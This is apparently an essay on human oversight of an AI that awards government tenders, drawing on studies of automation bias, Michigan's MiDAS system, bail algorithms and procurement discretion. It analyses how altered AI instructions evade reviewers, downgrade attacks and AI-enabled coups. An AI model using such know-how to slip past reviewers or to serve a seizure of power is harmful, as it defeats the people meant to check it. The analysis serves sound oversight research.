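Most of the damage is there from the start, because the government has already cut the staff from 100 to 20. Even if people have to take over while the AI is new, four-fifths of the tenders go unsettled. Keeping those 20 staff in perfect practice would not change that, but it would let the office deal with 240 urgent cases in 18 days instead of only 84.

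A three-day outage hardly matters in either case, since most tenders can wait that long. In a six-month outage, the shortage of staff gets worse every week, but the shortage of skill should ease as the newcomers learn. But they will need teachers, and after ten years only seven people in the office will ever have judged a bid themselves.

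## Do people who act on its outputs catch its errors?

Officials who check the AI's awards every day at least keep reading bids, which is one reason to use them as human intermediaries and not only as a standby. In the hypothetical country, one of the 20 remaining officials would have to approve each award before a company got the contract. If an administrator had altered the AI to favour company B, an official could block the bridge contract. But the official would have to notice that something was wrong and then reject the award, and people often fail to do one or the other.

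### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Many governments allow officials to use algorithms on condition that a person checks the results. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining the word.

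Green argues that these policies have two flaws. The first is that most research suggests people cannot do what the policies expect of them. Automation bias leads people to make errors of omission, failing to act because the system raised no alarm, and errors of commission, following its advice despite evidence that it is wrong. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. Explaining the algorithm's reasoning, a popular remedy, can make people trust wrong advice more.

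Green also sees one of Bainbridge's ironies here, since governments adopt algorithms to do better than officials and then ask the same officials to find the algorithms' mistakes. Green thinks finding those mistakes is harder than making the original decision. Wisconsin's Supreme Court ran into a similar problem in 2016, when it let judges consider a computer's risk score in sentencing. It upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score, but there is no reason to use a score that may never change a sentence.

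The second flaw is that the promise of human review makes a bad system look safe and shifts the blame to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the investigators were blamed by the technology companies and by the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. If company B's bridge collapsed, the official who had approved the award would be just as easy to blame.

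Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they adopt it, with evidence from experiments that people can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green argues that until an agency has such evidence, everyone should assume that human oversight doesn't work. This seems a sensible burden of proof, but approval doesn't prevent an administrator from editing the AI's instructions later. Green also asks agencies to keep monitoring how staff use the algorithm, which might reveal that they approve everything it recommends.

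Some evidence goes against Green's view. Green mentions that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that resembled their real work. Other studies of this kind did find the bias, but their evidence for it was much weaker. Many of the remaining studies paid online workers who had no stake in the answer and good reason to hurry. Tender officials are experts with a stake in the answer, but they may also have reason to hurry.

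### What a reviewer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions that a person must meet to oversee an AI effectively. Overseers need access to enough knowledge to see a risk and know what would reduce it. They need the power to change the outcome. They need self-control, meaning that they can choose a course of action and carry it through, which an exhausted or very bored person may be unable to do. Finally, they need fitting intentions, meaning that they want to do the job properly.

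An official in the tender office could fail to meet any of these conditions. An official who sees only the final scores doesn't know enough to question them. If an official can reject an award but the AI returns the same winner an hour later, the official has what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option". An official near the end of a long list may no longer be paying attention, and one whose promotion depends on speed has a reason not to check carefully.

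Sterz and colleagues add that knowledge, power and self-control together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. If so, it is unfair to blame an official who had no realistic chance of spotting an altered award. Such an official may not feel responsible either. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment on AI oversight that involved a drone crash. Participants without a meaningful choice felt that they knew less and had less to do with the crash. This finding is about how participants felt, not how well they did the job, but an official who feels uninvolved will probably not check very carefully.

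A system's reliability also makes its errors harder for reviewers to catch. When the system is nearly always right, reviewers can reasonably spend their attention elsewhere, and if nothing bad happens for a while, this can turn into what psychologists call "learned carelessness". An attacker who alters only 20 awards in 2,000 can exploit this, because officials learn from the other 1,980 that approval is safe.

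### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan has published unusually detailed figures on errors that real officials failed to catch. Its Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion after the 2008 recession, and state auditors found that it might have missed millions of dollars in overpaid benefits. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* recounts that the agency commissioned an automated system, MiDAS, to check claims and identify fraud. According to Government Technology, MiDAS operated without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015 and decided cases dating back to 2007.

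The law set penalties for fraud at 400 per cent, according to the Associated Press (2017). Carr describes people who lost wages, cars and homes because of false findings. Some went bankrupt. Lawyers who challenged the findings discovered that the state could not produce evidence to support them. In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people.

The agency later reviewed its fraud findings and published results at several stages:

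| Who made the fraud finding | Early results | Final results, August 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 93% of 22,427 reversed | 85% of 40,195 reversed |
| Computer, then staff | 47.5% of 14,454 reversed | 44% of 22,589 reversed |

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system was wrong 93 per cent of the time. This is the best-known figure, but it covers only the findings that the agency checked first, all of which the computer had made alone. The agency reversed 20,965 of these and upheld 1,462, according to the Associated Press (2017). The 85 per cent figure comes from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), which covers nearly twice as many computer-only findings.

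Both figures can be right. If the final total includes the early cases and their results did not change, the agency reversed about 74 per cent of the remaining 17,800, which brings the overall rate down to 85 per cent. This estimate is approximate because the agency's counts of the two kinds of case changed between reports. The two figures for findings with staff involvement differ because the agency published the 47.5 per cent figure about halfway through its review.

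Findings that involved staff therefore had a much lower error rate, but staff still failed to catch the errors in about 9,900 findings that the agency later reversed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the reasons for the first 6,872 of these reversals. In 72 per cent of them, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost the job would seem to have earned $500 every week, including the eight weeks on benefits. The federal labour department later disallowed this method.

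An investigator who accepted the averaging would have reached the same wrong answer as the computer, however carefully they checked the sums. Tender officials could make the same mistake, because if they checked the scores against instructions that included the added line about steel, they would wrongly conclude that company B deserved its points.

The error rate was 85 per cent in cases without staff involvement and 44 per cent in cases with it, but staff may not account for the whole difference. Nobody assigned cases to staff at random, and investigators may have received different kinds of cases. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), the cases with staff involvement also included contact with the claimant. Those claimants had perhaps answered the agency's letters, and their answers may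 have helped as much as the investigator's judgment.

The figures also leave out everyone whom investigators cleared, because the agency reviewed only cases that had ended in a penalty. Staff may have stopped many false accusations that don't appear in the table, but this probably can't explain the whole gap. Suppose 85 per cent of the accusations that reached investigators were false, and investigators upheld every true one. They would have had to clear about 62,000 cases to bring the share of false findings down to 44 per cent. That is nearly as many cases as there were findings in the final review. More likely, a larger share of the accusations they received were true to begin with.

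A reversal does not prove that the person was innocent. When the computer's fraud finding rested on averaged wages, the agency reversed it unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which many employers were slow to do. In most of the reversed cases, people had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat.

### What experiments add

Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researchers know which answers are wrong and can assign people at random. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves. They scored each person on seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

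People caught 82 per cent of misprints and about 77 per cent of figures from the wrong year or category. But they caught only 31 per cent of the errors that required them to understand the rules about which figures counted. An altered tender score would usually be of this last kind, since a 72 doesn't look wrong until someone reads the bid and works out that it deserved a 64.

Beck and colleagues also varied the working conditions. Half the participants had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions than the other participants, but their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 per cent against 66, because they also rejected fewer correct ones. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, but it was only 75 pence. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did.

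In this experiment, more than half of the scored suggestions were wrong. A tender official might see one altered award in a hundred and would have far less reason to stay alert. That suggests an official would catch fewer than 31 per cent of altered awards, but expertise and a personal stake in the result should help. Nobody seems to have measured the combined effect of these differences for tenders.

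Training may help too. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants saw a picture of an aircraft and said whether it was their own side's or the enemy's. They then received advice, which sometimes came from an AI and was sometimes wrong, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the public switched to a wrong answer in 9.0 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent.

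These low rates include trials in which the AI was right. When the advice was wrong, the researchers' statistical model predicts that the public would follow it 18.2 per cent of the time and the cadets 8.3 per cent. The cadets still did about twice as well, but it is not clear that their military training was the reason. They took part in 2025 and the public in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice answers right against 52 per cent for the public, which is barely better than guessing. The gap remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but other differences between the groups may matter.

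A recommendation can also affect reviewers in ways that their accuracy doesn't reveal. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people word puzzles and asked whether a theme connected some of the words. Some had no help, some saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time, and some could explore the evidence without a recommendation.

Benk and Miller analysed the answers with signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell true cases from false ones (*d′*) from how much evidence they want before they say yes (*c*):

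*d′* = Z(*H*) − Z(*F*)

*c* = −½ [Z(*H*) + Z(*F*)]

Here *H* is the share of true themes that a person accepts, and *F* is the share of false themes that they accept. Z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so Z(0.5) is zero. Suppose a strict reviewer accepts 69 per cent of true cases and 7 per cent of false ones, while a lenient reviewer accepts 93 per cent of true cases and 31 per cent of false ones. Both have a *d′* of about 2, and if half the cases are true, both are right 81 per cent of the time. But the lenient reviewer accepts more than four times as many false cases.

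In the experiment, a plain recommendation lowered the threshold *c* by 0.19 compared with no help, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had roughly the same threshold as people without help. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so an agency that measured only accuracy would have missed the change. More knowledgeable participants solved the puzzles better but were no stricter, from which Benk and Miller conclude that expertise gives no protection. That conclusion is rather strong, since they tested members of the public on word puzzles, not professionals at their own work.

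### How many corrupted awards would officials stop?

A rough calculation shows what these results could mean for the tender office. The share of corrupted awards that officials stop depends on how many awards they review, how often they notice a problem and how often they act on it:

share stopped = share reviewed × chance of noticing × chance of acting

If officials review every award, notice 30 per cent of the corrupted ones and reject 70 per cent of those they notice, they stop 21 per cent of the corrupted awards (1.0 × 0.3 × 0.7). With 20 altered awards in a month, they would stop about four and approve the other 16. The 30 per cent is close to the 31 per cent that Beck and colleagues found for errors that required an understanding of the rules. The 70 per cent is a guess that allows for officials who doubt themselves or don't want to delay a contract.

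Even a 0.3 chance of noticing may be too high, because 20 officials reviewing 2,000 awards have only a fifth of the time that a full evaluation used to take, or perhaps an hour and a half per tender instead of about a working day. The experiments don't show how much having less time affects accuracy. Beck and colleagues found almost no correlation between time and accuracy before adjusting for other differences between participants, but slower participants did somewhat better after the adjustment. If the chance of noticing fell to 0.1, officials would stop only 7 per cent of corrupted awards.

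They could instead evaluate 400 awards fully and let the other 1,600 through unread. If a full evaluation gave them an 80 per cent chance of noticing a corrupted award, they would stop 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 11 per cent, of the corrupted awards. On these assumptions, a quick look at every award is better if they would notice more than 16 per cent of the corrupted ones that way.

Stopping a fifth of the corrupted awards leaves most of the losing bidders unprotected, but it could alert officials to the corruption. If officials had an independent 21 per cent chance of rejecting each of the 20 altered awards, they would have a 99 per cent chance of rejecting at least one (1 − 0.79^20). Someone would then have to ask why the AI had got it wrong, but the natural response is to correct that award and move on. The chances may also not be independent, because a single well-disguised instruction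 can make all 20 awards look right for the same reason, as wage averaging did in thousands of Michigan cases.

### What helps reviewers

Having officials judge a case before they see the AI's answer is a promising measure, as it is with auditors. Green cites experiments in which this improved joint decisions, and Sterz and colleagues explain that seeing the machine's answer early draws people's attention to evidence that supports it. The participants in the aircraft experiment all gave their own answer first, which may be one reason they followed wrong advice fairly rarely. But people tend to like a system less when it makes them think first, and judging a case independently takes as long as evaluating it in full.

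The tender office could therefore use this method only for its 40 largest contracts, which would take up about half the officials' month. That would leave about a tenth of the old evaluation time for each of the other awards, so better protection for the bridge would mean less for the desks.

Simpler changes might make officials more likely to act. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may let a bad output stand. In an experiment by Beck and colleagues, people did reject fewer suggestions when rejecting meant more work. An office could require the same short written reason for approving as for rejecting, so that both take the same effort. It could also choose sceptical reviewers, who might notice more errors, but the sceptics in the experiment also rejected more correct suggestions.

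Officials also need information that did not come through the AI. In Michigan, 15 per cent of the early reversals in cases with staff involvement came after the agency contacted the claimant and learned something new. A tender official who calls company B's last client may hear about the two late projects, which are missing from the register and therefore from the AI's summary.

### When attackers go after the reviewers

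Someone who has corrupted the AI also has a reason to corrupt the people who check it. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) argue that human oversight gives attackers new targets in *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, a paper mainly from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. They relate the threats to the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out. Tampering with the AI undermines reviewers' knowledge of how it behaves, and flooding their network with traffic can take away their power to intervene. An attacker who threatens reviewers, or who tricks them out of their passwords and acts in their name, takes away their self-control, and one who bribes them changes their intentions.

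Bribing a reviewer may also be safer than bribing an official who picks the winners. The reviewer only has to approve what the AI recommends, as most reviewers usually do. If the award later looks suspicious, the reviewer can blame automation bias, and investigators will struggle to prove otherwise.

Ditz and colleagues recommend using realistic exercises to train staff to recognise impostors and false messages. They also recommend a clear procedure for reporting threats, a secure channel for whistleblowers, and rules requiring staff to disclose conflicts of interest. The technical measures they suggest are encryption, monitoring for intruders and regular tests by a team that plays the attacker. These are standard precautions, and Ditz and colleagues do not test how well they protect reviewers. They also note that reviewers who can alter the log files can hide what they have done, so reviewers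 should not be able to change the log of approvals.

The tender office could also have a reviewer drawn by lot for each award and keep the name secret until the review begins. Someone who had bribed one of the 20 officials would then have only a 5 per cent chance of that official reviewing the bridge award. As with audit samples, someone outside the agency would have to make the draw.

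## Do the old failures return when people decide instead?

An official who overrides the AI and takes the bridge contract away from company B may be stopping a fraud or favouring a cousin at company A, and the two overrides look the same from outside. The best evidence on whether officials who use their own judgment make more errors comes from American courts and child protection agencies, while the best evidence on favouritism comes from public procurement in Italy and Hungary.

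### Bail judges who overrule an algorithm

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 of these decisions by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges could overrule it for any reason, and did so in 12 per cent of cases where it recommended release and 54 per cent where it recommended detention.

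The law tells these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so in principle researchers can check whether the judges or the algorithm predicted it better. But when a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody learns how that person would have behaved.

Angelova and colleagues could get around this because defendants reach judges more or less at random, depending on who is on shift. Every judge therefore sees a similar mix of people, but some release nearly all of them and others far fewer. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who committed misconduct, then extended a line through the points to a release rate of 100 per cent. They estimated that 14.7 per cent of defendants would commit misconduct if judges released everyone. They did the same for defendants below various risk scores to work out how the algorithm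 would have done at any release rate. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that lenient judges would not look careless just for letting more people go.

By this measure, 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, misconduct among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. An estimated 69 per cent of judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random. Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9 per cent committed misconduct, more than the estimate for releasing everybody. The 69 per cent figure is quite uncertain, with a standard error of 14 points, but the 90 per cent figure held up well when the researchers changed their methods and their definition of misconduct.

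The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did and made similar use of the information available to it. They seem to have done better because of how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more easily swayed by unrelated cases. After a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate fell by 5.6 points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate did not fall.

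It would be hard to let only the best judges override, because they are difficult to identify. Years of experience and political party did not predict which judges were best, although former police officers were less likely to be among them. Even with about 600 cases per judge, the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably. A tender office would find this even harder because it gets much slower feedback on its decisions.

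A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, suggests the opposite. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) showed a judge an algorithm's bail advice in some cases and withheld it in others. The advice made no significant difference to how often the judge was wrong, and following the algorithm alone would have led to more errors. But in the cases where the judge didn't see the advice, the algorithm recommended cash bail about 37 per cent of the time, while the judge imposed it only 25 per cent of the time. The trial counted unnecessary cash bail as an error, so the algorithm may have done worse partly because it was stricter, and not because it predicted behaviour less well. Angelova and colleagues removed that difference by comparing judge and algorithm at the same release rate.

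### Advice as cover

An algorithm's advice can also change the consequences a decision has for the person who makes it. Judges in Kentucky could already see defendants' predicted risk levels. In June 2011, a new law left those predictions unchanged but began recommending that judges not require money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) found that judges had waived money bail for 31 per cent of these defendants before the law, and that the law raised this by about 15 percentage points. Part of the increase may have come from judges who had ignored the risk levels until the law made them consider them. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases.

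Albright's explanation is that the recommendation gave judges a defense against blame. If a released defendant committed a crime, the judge could say the state had advised the release.

Judges still departed from the advice very often. If they had always followed it, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 points, according to the American Constitution Society (2018), but it rose by only four, from 63 to 67 per cent. Lenient decisions rose by more than releases did, probably because many defendants would have paid their bail anyway. Albright found that judges rejected lenient advice more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk. The researcher Megan Stevenson told The Intercept (2020) that judges took "moderate risk" to mean low risk in a white defendant and higher risk in a Black one. Although the advice was the same for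 both, the judges' discretion brought the racial disparity back.

A corrupted recommendation also protects officials who follow it from blame. If the bridge fails, an official who approved company B can point to the AI, while one who insisted on company A will be blamed personally. Public scrutiny may make officials more cautious without making them more accurate. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before an election, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain defendants, with little change in defendants' misconduct.

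### Child protection, where overrides helped

Human judgment did better in child protection. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, with help from a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20. For a time, the tool miscalculated some of its inputs, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with the correct ones. Among reports that showed a score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale.

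Staff could still look at the original records, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do equally well.

Staff in the same county also narrowed the racial gap in investigation rates. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, calculate that following the tool alone would have meant investigating 67.9 per cent of Black children and 50.0 per cent of white children, a gap of 17.9 points. Staff using the tool investigated 50.2 and 43.1 per cent, a gap of 7.1 points. It is unclear whether staff were also more accurate. The first analysis found the tool more accurate by 4.5 points, but after the county supplied corrected data, staff were ahead by 2 points.

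*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 4,681 cases at another American agency. Teams of about five people chose which families to investigate, and for some families they could consult a risk score. Children in those families later had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall. Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the score did better than the score alone would have. They had to calculate this indirectly because the law did not let them leave any decisions to the algorithm.

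The child protection workers had a much better chance than the bail judges to learn something useful. The judges usually made up their minds from a written report before a hearing that lasted under five minutes. The child protection workers had the caller's account of what was happening now, the family's records and, in the trial, colleagues to argue with. Some of the scores in Allegheny were also wrong, so overrides could correct real errors. Overrides seem to help when officials know something relevant that the system doesn't, and to do harm when officials mostly reinterpret information it has already counted. Even good advice may not change much, since *Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, finds that AI has had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

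### From honest mistakes to favouritism

Nobody suggests that the judges in these studies sold their decisions, but officials who award contracts face a greater temptation to do so. Several governments have in effect run experiments on this by changing how much freedom officials have in awarding contracts.

Until 2011, Italian authorities could use negotiated procedures only in limited circumstances for public works with a base price above €500,000. A reform then raised the threshold to €1 million (VoxEU, *Public procurement*). *Discretion and Supplier Selection in Public Procurement* (Baltrunaite, Giorgiantonio and colleagues, 2018) found that a larger share of municipal contracts then went to firms with a local politician among their administrators or shareholders. The winning firms were also less productive. Both effects were concentrated in lower-quality agencies.

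Hungary stopped requiring open auctions for contracts with an expected value below a certain limit. Szucs (2017) found that the extra discretion this gave officials raised prices. An unusually large number of contracts also had expected values just under the limit, which suggests that agencies chose the values to avoid an auction.

Other results are more favorable to officials. In *Rules, Discretion, and Corruption in Procurement*, Decarolis, Fisman and colleagues used confidential Italian records of firms and officials under investigation for corruption, and found that a large rise in discretionary procedures in the 2000s had a minimal effect on corruption overall. In an earlier version, they linked negotiated awards to corruption only when fewer firms took part than the rules required. But firms under investigation won more often when officials scored bids on discretionary criteria. The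 hypothetical country's bridge tender uses such criteria, with 40 of its 100 points for things other than price.

Discretion can improve the choice of supplier. In an analysis on VoxEU, public bodies that manipulated contract values to gain discretion were less likely to pick financially risky firms. They also gave more repeat contracts, which could reflect favouritism or sensible loyalty to firms that had done good work.

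These studies compare officials under tighter and looser rules, and none of them involved an AI. An AI that scores every bid the same way resembles a very tight rule. If that comparison holds, how much favouritism returns when officials take over from the AI will depend heavily on the agency and on which rules it keeps.

### How suspicious should officials be?

Suppose officials in the hypothetical country suspect that someone has corrupted the AI, but they aren't sure. They can follow it anyway or decide the tenders themselves. Let *m* be the share of awards that a sound system gets wrong, *h* the share that people get wrong, *k* the share that a corrupted system gets wrong, and *p* the probability of corruption. If officials follow the AI, the share of wrong awards they should expect is

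(1 − *p*)*m* + *pk*

If they decide alone, it is *h*. People therefore do better only when

*p* > (*h* − *m*) / (*k* − *m*)

Suppose an AI gets 5 per cent of awards wrong when it is sound and 60 per cent when it is corrupted, while people get 15 per cent wrong. The two options produce the same average error rate when the chance of corruption is (15 − 5) ÷ (60 − 5), or about 18 per cent. If the chance is lower than that, replacing the AI with people will cause more errors on average than it prevents.

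General unease about the administrators would not justify a switch on these figures, since even the riskier arrangement in the earlier example had only a 14 per cent chance of corruption. But specific evidence can quickly change the answer. Suppose officials first put the chance that the AI is corrupted at 2 per cent, and auditors then find a pattern of disagreements that is ten times as likely if it is corrupted as if it is not. The probability rises to 17 per cent, just short of the break-even point. A second, independent warning of the same strength would raise it to 67 per cent.

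The result also depends on how accurately people decide. If they are out of practice and get 30 per cent of awards wrong, the break-even point rises to 45 per cent.

The formula fails when a careful attacker alters only a few awards. Changing 20 of the month's 2,000 awards raises the AI's error rate from 5 to 6 per cent, still far below the 15 per cent for people. Under the formula, officials should therefore follow the AI even if they are certain that someone has corrupted it.

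That seems wrong, because the formula treats all errors as equal. Honest mistakes may help one company this month and another the next, whereas all 20 altered awards favour company B and may include the largest contracts. The country could decide that a sold award is 20 times as bad as an honest mistake. If people made only honest mistakes, the break-even point would then be 0.5 per cent (10 ÷ 20). But people sell awards too, and in the old office up to 5 per cent could be for sale, compared with the 1 per cent that this attacker altered. When the corruption of the AI is small and targeted, it may be better to check the biggest awards by hand and find the altered instruction than to hand all the tenders back to officials.

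The formula also assumes that people decide either everything or nothing. An official who can choose when to step in might follow the AI whenever it picks a favoured company and override it only when it doesn't. Overrides could stay rare, and each might look reasonable on its own. The Hungarian agencies seem to have used their discretion in a similarly selective way.

Finally, the formula counts only the tenders that somebody decides. With 20 officials left, four-fifths of the month's tenders would still be waiting.

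### Breaking the AI to reach the officials

If bribery returns when people take over from the AI, anyone who would gain from bribery has a reason to force the switch. In a downgrade attack, the attacker forces a system onto a weaker backup mode and then exploits it. The term comes from network security, where an attacker may trick two computers into using an old form of encryption that is easier to break.

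Company B may have no way to alter the AI's scores but know an official who takes bribes. While the AI picks the winners, the official has little to offer in return for a bribe. If the AI goes down the week the bridge tender is due, the official may decide instead. Company B might be able to cause the outage without breaking into the system, by flooding its network with traffic. It could also plant a clumsy alteration for the auditors to find, so that the government switches the AI off. Better detection would make that trick easier. A dishonest official could get the same result by reporting a false suspicion.

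Nobody seems to have documented a downgrade attack on a governing AI, but the incentive is clear. Suppose company B would make a $2 million profit on the bridge, and its friend in the office can ask to handle the case. A well-timed outage is then worth almost $2 million to the company after the bribe, compared with the $16,800 assumed earlier for a break-in.

Assigning cases at random, as the office could do with reviewers, makes the attack less attractive. But even a 5 per cent chance of getting the one corrupt official is worth $100,000 to company B, about six times the cost of the attack.

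A panel of three officials drawn by lot and deciding by majority is harder to corrupt than a single official, because one corrupt member cannot decide the outcome alone. If two of the 20 officials are corrupt, the chance that both sit on the panel is 1.6 per cent, compared with a 10 per cent chance that a single official drawn by lot is corrupt. This assumes that panel members don't influence each other, which is doubtful in an office where the boss takes part in the scheme, as prosecutors allege in Albania. Panels might also make fairer decisions, since Grimon and Mills found that the algorithm reduced disparities more when larger teams used it. But if three people have to evaluate each tender, the office can settle only about 133 a month instead of 400.

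Making officials record their reasons is cheaper but easier to evade. Judges in Kentucky could depart from the recommendation by saying a few words on the phone, such as "flight risk". For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work in or around the American pretrial system. Officers in Virginia who formally override a risk assessment must explain why to the court in writing. But many pretrial workers told Riley they also influenced the inputs or results informally, sometimes without leaving a digital trace. Even a simple question, such as whether a defendant has a job, left room for interpretation.

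A tender official could do the same by marking one of company A's finished projects as late and letting the AI score the bids again. The official would not have to explain an override, because there would be none. The office would therefore need to record who changed each input and why, as well as any overrides.

Limits on emergency awards are probably the best defence, because they reduce what an attacker can win. During an outage, officials might be allowed to sign only short contracts for urgent needs. They could pay for temporary supports under the bridge but not the full repair, so company B would gain little by taking the AI offline. The Italian evidence suggests keeping the minimum number of bidders even in an emergency, and awarding simple purchases on price alone. The Hungarian evidence suggests that officials will set contract values just below any cap, so the cap should apply to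 the total each supplier receives during the outage.

Once the AI is working again, the government could also have it score the emergency awards, and investigate any that the AI would have given to someone else. Officials who took bribes during the outage would risk exposure within weeks. This check is useless if the AI went offline because someone had corrupted it and engineers have not yet found everything the intruder changed.

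## Is the power of officials to refuse a safeguard worth keeping?

Officials sometimes refuse an order because it is unlawful. Suppose the hypothetical country's ruling party wants to punish companies that gave money to the opposition, and tells the tender office to mark down their bids. In the old office, all hundred officials would have had to be given that order. If each had an independent one-in-20 chance of refusing and making the order public, the chance that at least one would do so would be more than 99 per cent (1 − 0.95^100).

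With the AI, the order becomes a line in its instructions. If two administrators have to agree to the change, the chance that at least one of them exposes it is about 10 per cent (1 − 0.95^2). The 20 officials who approve the awards can't refuse an order they never see. Automation removed the freedom that some officials in the old office used to sell contracts, but the others would have needed that same freedom to refuse this order.

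### The argument about AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who study the effects of advanced AI, apply similar reasoning to the worst abuse of all. They argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a state. Part of their case concerns the people whom AI would replace:

1. Even dictators have needed many people's cooperation, including soldiers to use force and civil servants to carry out decisions.
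2. Some of those people have refused unethical or illegal orders, and their refusal has been a crucial check on power.
3. Advanced AI could do these people's work and be loyal to a single leader.
4. A leader with such a workforce could therefore seize power without winning anyone over.

Rulers need cooperation, but perhaps from fewer people than this suggests. Davidson and colleagues themselves note that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way. They also cite more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and enough people went along with each one. But people can restrain a ruler without refusing anything. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that a government cannot do too much harm to the group it recruits its soldiers and police from, because those soldiers and police might overthrow it or let someone else do so.

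### Who refused in Seoul, and who complied

The best recent evidence that refusal can work comes from South Korea. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops and police to the National Assembly, which had the power to demand that he lift martial law. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) describes several officers who resisted. Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused three times to let helicopters carrying troops cross Seoul's airspace because nobody would clearly explain the purpose of the flight. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who had orders to bring lawmakers out of the building, told his troops to wait on the far side of a bridge. A legal officer, Ryu Ga-young, advised the army's 1st Corps that the declaration was unconstitutional and that its own orders were therefore illegal, and the corps sent no troops.

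The refusals in the airspace control room delayed the helicopters by 40 minutes. They arrived at 11.40 pm, and the Assembly voted to demand an end to martial law at 1.02 am. Without the delay, the troops would have had about two hours to stop the vote instead of an hour and 22 minutes. Nobody can know whether that would have been enough. The Diplomat (2025) also gives lower-ranking soldiers much of the credit for the operation's failure, and cites special forces units that were poorly coordinated.

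Lawmakers and citizens helped the officers by barricading the entrances, according to Just Security. In April 2025 the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office. The court said in its judgment, translated in *South Korea's Court Impeaches President Yoon Seok-yeol* (2025), that the Assembly could vote so quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders passively.

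Other officials complied that night. The national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, sent police to seal off the Assembly, though he did not help arrest lawmakers or find the politicians, journalists and judges on a list he received. Some lawmakers had to climb over the wall to get in, and others never got in. Associated Press' *South Korea's Constitutional Court removes police chief over martial law involvement* (2025) reports that Cho lost his post a year later for deploying hundreds of officers. Soldiers also entered the election commission without a warrant, took the phones of staff on duty and photographed the computer system.

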